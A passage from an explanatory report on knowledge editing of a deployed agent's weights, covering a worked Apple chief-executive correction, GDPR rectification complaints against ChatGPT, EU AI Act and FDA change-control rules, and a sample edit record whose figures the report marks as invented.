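It also means the firm has to preserve the record, because a $\Delta W$ computed for one model is useless for the next, while the record can be used to produce a new edit for any model. To withdraw a correction, the firm would mark its record as retracted and reapply the remaining edits to the original weights, so that no trace of the withdrawn edit remains in them. Gao and colleagues also require a retraction to cover everything derived from the record, which for an agent would include summaries and unsent drafts.

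The paper is a position statement, and nobody has yet tested the full arrangement. Regenerating the weights also doesn't guarantee that they will reflect the record. Gao and colleagues cite results for Doc-to-LoRA, a system that turns a document into an adapter. Its accuracy on facts that contradict the model's training fell from 68% to 16% as the model's prior for the old fact grew stronger.

### When is an edit still worth making?

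The letter-writing agent probably doesn't need its weights edited yet. The firm could keep a dated directory of chief executives and have a program put the right entry in the prompt before each letter. If the model still wrote to Cook, the firm could reword the entry to name the task, or try a model that follows its notes better, such as Qwen3 14B, which repeated the old fact about a tenth as often as Llama did.

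The case for an edit is stronger when the agent can't know which note to look up. Suppose a client asks the agent to invite the heads of the companies that make its employees' phones. The request doesn't mention Apple, so a search of the notes may miss the record about Ternus, whereas a fact in the weights is available once the model works out that Apple is one of the companies. The results on multi-step questions make this plausible, although Zhao and Wu gave the models the relevant notes and found that edits alone did very badly. The firm should therefore keep the note as well, and check that using both doesn't lead the agent to name Ternus as the head of other companies.

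The correction should also be stable, well sourced and true for every user, and the firm should have few enough corrections to retest each one. A client's home address meets almost none of these conditions and belongs in a record that the firm can find and delete. Even a good edit may soon become unnecessary. When the firm moves to a model trained after September 2026, it should first ask the unedited model who runs Apple, because the new weights may already contain the answer.

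## What would law and deployment practice require?

The two EU laws most relevant to an edited agent are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies when an edited fact concerns a living person, and the AI Act, whose strictest rules apply to agents used for certain sensitive purposes. Neither law mentions knowledge editing, so a firm has to infer from general rules what an edit must achieve and which records to keep.

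Even the Apple correction could fall under the GDPR if the firm operates in the EU. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, defines personal data as any information about an identifiable living person, which covers who runs Apple. Its definition of processing includes altering and erasing data, so the firm has to justify any edit to personal data.

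### How does the GDPR treat false statements?

Under Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, organisations must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them rectified, and Article 17 lets them have data erased in cases such as when an organisation no longer needs it or has processed it unlawfully. Organisations must also be able to demonstrate that they comply, which an edit record could help them do.

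Several people have used these rules against chatbots. In April 2024 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained that ChatGPT repeatedly got a public figure's date of birth wrong. (Christakis, in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR*, writes that the person is presumed to be Max Schrems, noyb's founder.) According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it considered correction impossible. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but this would have blocked all other information about them. Olejnik, a privacy researcher who had complained earlier, reports that OpenAI at one point tried to comply by blocking output.

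A date of birth suits editors well because it has one subject, one relation and one wrong object, which is the kind of error they were built to fix. ROME and MEMIT had existed for about two years by then, so calling the correction "impossible" was arguably too strong. But researchers had mostly tested them on much smaller models, and OpenAI would have had to make the correction last through later updates.

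noyb's second complaint is a much worse fit for editing. ChatGPT had answered the question "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" with a story in which Holmen, a Norwegian who isn't a public figure, murdered two of his sons and went to prison for 21 years. The story was false, but it had the right home town and the right number of sons. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) asks Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen.

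A standard edit replaces one object with another, but Holmen has no public role that could replace "convicted murderer". The right answer is that the model has no information about him. Writing true details about a private person into the weights would add personal data to the model. The story also contains several claims, so editing one might leave the others in place.

There may not have been an old fact to replace. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that hallucinations are new content rather than copies of errors in the training data. Jansen also says that whether a hallucination about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. The story about Holmen looks factual because it includes his real name and home town.

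ChatGPT stopped telling the story after an update. noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's new ability to search the web for information about people, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*. But noyb and Holmen remain concerned that the model may still hold the false information. In late November 2026, noyb still listed the complaint as pending, with Ireland's Data Protection Commission in charge.

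### Would an edit comply if the old fact is recoverable?

Suppose OpenAI had edited the date of birth so that the model gave the right date in ordinary use, but a specially designed prompt could still bring back the wrong one. OpenAI could argue that the GDPR requires reasonable steps, and that few people would rely on a date they had to extract that way. Holmen's concern suggests the opposite argument, that a false statement remains a problem as long as it stays in the model.

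The legal requirements depend largely on whether the weights contain personal data, which regulators disagree about. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models don't store personal data, so people's rights concern a system's inputs and outputs. On that view, an edit that reliably corrects the output is enough.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, prefers to decide case by case. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion doesn't address editing, but an edited model could easily fail this test because ordinary text prompts can sometimes bring back the old answer.

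An edit therefore has a reasonable chance of satisfying the right to rectification, as long as the correction holds in letters and long conversations as well as in answers to direct questions. It is a weak basis for claiming that information has been erased. A firm that uses an edit to suppress a client's home address shouldn't tell the client that the address is gone. The firm would also need to filter the agent's output and delete the address from notes and old letters.

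Recent statements by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) don't resolve this. The contents list of its September report has headings on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy or rectification. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, covers training models but not correcting them. According to the regulator, training AI models on private communications doesn't comply with the GDPR, and several companies have promised not to do it.

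That is a serious obstacle for agents like TMEM that train on their own sessions, if those sessions include a user's email. It is less clear whether a single edit based on an email would count as training. The question doesn't arise for the Apple edit, because its source is a public announcement. Since the answer depends on where an edit came from, this is another reason to record the source of every edit.

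### What does the AI Act require?

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. A letter-writing agent is very unlikely to qualify, but an agent that decides on personal loans would.

*Article 12* (European Commission, official online copy), on record-keeping, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify a risk or a "substantial modification", and events needed to monitor the system in use.

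Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a record of every weight change, but other parts of the Act, as adopted in 2024, come closer. Providers (the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name) must describe relevant changes in the system's technical documentation and have procedures for managing modifications. An operator who edits a high-risk agent should also put the hash of the current weights in every log entry. Otherwise, nobody could tell from the log whether the agent made a decision before or after an edit.

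None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Official technical standards are also late. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and most of the others are still in development.

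### When does an edit create new duties?

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect whether the system meets those requirements or alter its intended purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment. If another company makes the change, it takes on the provider's obligations, as Mills (2026) also reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

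This test depends on what a change does, not on how many weights it alters. Correcting one company's address in a loan agent would normally be too minor to count. But a single edit can occasionally wreck a model, as the one about Elon Musk and Twitter did, and such damage would clearly affect a loan agent's compliance. The operator can't know which kind of edit it has made until it tests the model.

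The Commission uses a different test for general-purpose models, on which most agents run. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Any realistic number of ROME edits would take far less. The threshold makes sense for large training runs, but a change that takes little computation can have large effects without reaching it.

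Under the AI Act, if a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment and technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. It is debatable whether a system that people edit by hand "continues to learn", but the Act's general definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes.

### Getting a change approved in advance

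The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of this idea for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in 2022, and in December 2024 the agency completed its guidance for devices that use AI.

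The plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** which specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will develop, test and release each change, and what results count as acceptable.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA's guidance discusses retraining, not knowledge editing, but the structure suits edits well. The letter-writing firm could write a plan for replacing the names of chief executives that accepts only each company's own announcement as a source. The protocol would specify one set of tests for every edit and the scores needed for release.

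The third part matters most for sequential editing, because edits can hold for a long time and then fail all at once, as MEMIT's did. A plan should therefore limit how many edits a model receives, and the firm should choose the limit by testing that many edits on a copy.

A plan authorizes a type of edit before anyone knows the particular facts, so an edit based on a forged press release would comply with the firm's plan unless the protocol required someone to check the announcement on Apple's website.

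### An edit ledger and a gradual release

Zhang and colleagues propose an "edit ledger" for changes to a model's weights. Each entry has a version number and a "reverse-edit point", a state to which the operator can return. Their procedure for choosing and releasing an update has six steps:

1. If the fact changes often or sources conflict, use external memory instead.
2. If the update consists of a few clear facts, consider editing the weights.
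3. Record when the fact is valid, and edit related facts together if they belong to one event.
4. Publish the scores the edit must reach before making it.
5. Release the edited model to a small share of users and monitor it.
6. Roll back automatically if a score crosses its limit, and archive the evidence.

Under step 3, the firm should correct Cook's job together with Ternus's or decide explicitly to leave it out.

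For high-risk edits, Zhang and colleagues add a trial stage. The operator first makes the correction with SERAC, an editor that keeps new facts outside the model, and merges it into the weights only after it has worked for a small share of users. This is a good way to check whether a correction is wanted and correct, but it can't expose the side effects of $\Delta W$, because SERAC doesn't change the original weights. The firm would still need a second gradual release for the edited model.

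The tests cover the edited fact, its neighbours and material that should not change. Zhang and colleagues also call for tests of long texts, of conflicting and reversed edits, and of wordings unlike those used to make the edit. Their examples of acceptable results are around 90% reliability, around 95% locality and at most a 1% to 2% loss of general ability. They stress that each operator should adjust these numbers to its own risks.

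Judging by the tests of sequential editing, AlphaEdit could meet the limit on lost ability but would fall far short on locality.

The firm also needs enough test questions. If an edited model's true locality were only 95%, its chance of passing every locality question in a random sample of $n$ would be $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 59$. So even with a perfect score, the firm needs 59 questions to be 95% confident that locality exceeds 95%, and more if there are any failures. Reliability for a single edited question is either 0% or 100%, so for the Apple edit, the firm would have to apply the 90% reliability threshold to a set of rewordings and letters.

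Han and colleagues would add privacy leakage and interference between memories to the tests. They also argue that extra parameters count as a proper memory system only if the method specifies how to write, combine, retrieve and roll back their contents. The requirement about combining means that each ledger entry should list the edits already in the model.

These are proposals, and there is little evidence that developers follow them. Zhang and colleagues call the documentation of edits "an emerging practice", but the works they cite for this are research papers, benchmarks and two general guides to AI risk and security. They mention industrial case studies without naming any. In the complaints against OpenAI, the reported remedies were blocked output and, according to noyb, web search. Neither requires a knowledge edit. It is therefore unclear whether any developer corrects a deployed model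 by editing its weights.

### A sample edit record

A complete record of the Apple correction might look like this. The test results, hashes and version numbers are invented. The last column shows whether a firm could reliably fill in each field with current methods.

| Field | Entry | Reliable today? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Replace (Apple, chief executive, Tim Cook) with (Apple, chief executive, John Ternus) | Yes |
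| Source | Apple's announcement of April 2026, checked again on Apple's website on 1 September | Yes, if somebody really checks |
| Approval | Requested by the letters team, approved by the head of client relations | Yes |
| Base model | Version 14, hash 9c41…e07b, no earlier edits | Yes |
| Editor | ROME at layer 5; settings, covariance estimate and random texts on file | Yes |
| Weight change | Hash of ΔW 52fa…1d98; the result is version 15, hash c6d0…34ae | Yes |
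| Expected consequences | Change: who runs the maker of the iPhone. Keep: who ran Apple in 2020. Open: who will present the next product | Partly, because careful people may disagree |
| Test of effect | Names Ternus in 57 of 60 reworded questions, 28 of 30 letters, and 9 of 30 letters with old correspondence in the prompt | Partly, for the situations tested |
| Test of spread | Same answer as before for the heads of 196 of the 200 client companies whose keys the edit affects most; general benchmarks unchanged | Partly, because no test covers everything |
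| Release | Version 15 drafts 5% of letters for two weeks, and an employee reads each one before it goes out | Yes |
| Expiry | Review on 1 March 2027, at any change of model, or when Apple announces a new chief executive | The date, yes; the weights can't enforce it |
| Rollback plan | Restore version 14, correct notes and drafts written since the release, and repeat the tests | Yes for the weights, partly for the rest |
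| Old fact removed | Not claimed | No |

The fields that describe what the firm did are easy to fill in, but those that describe the edit's effect on the model depend on the choice of tests. In this example, the result for old correspondence should stop the release, even though the model answered the direct questions well. The approver could ask the firm to remove or date the old letters, or to add the dated directory entry to the prompt, and then test again. If the directory entry alone fixed the result for old correspondence, the approver might reasonably reject the edit.

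The weight change $\Delta W$ does not expire on its own, so a person or a scheduled program has to remove it. Zhang and colleagues point to AToKE, which attaches time windows to edited facts so that an operator can switch between old and new versions.

The rollback plan needs its own tests too. Chen and colleagues observe that one successful attempt proves that an attack works, but proving recovery requires checking every place where the unwanted influence could return. For the Apple edit, these places include the agent's notes, unsent drafts and any adapters it trained while version 15 was running. The firm should repeat the checks after the agent resumes work, since the agent might copy the withdrawn fact from a place nobody searched.

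If an edit is meant to remove a client's home address, the record should use a case number instead of the address and give a date by which the firm will delete the old weights and $\Delta W$. After that date, the record could still show that an edit took place.
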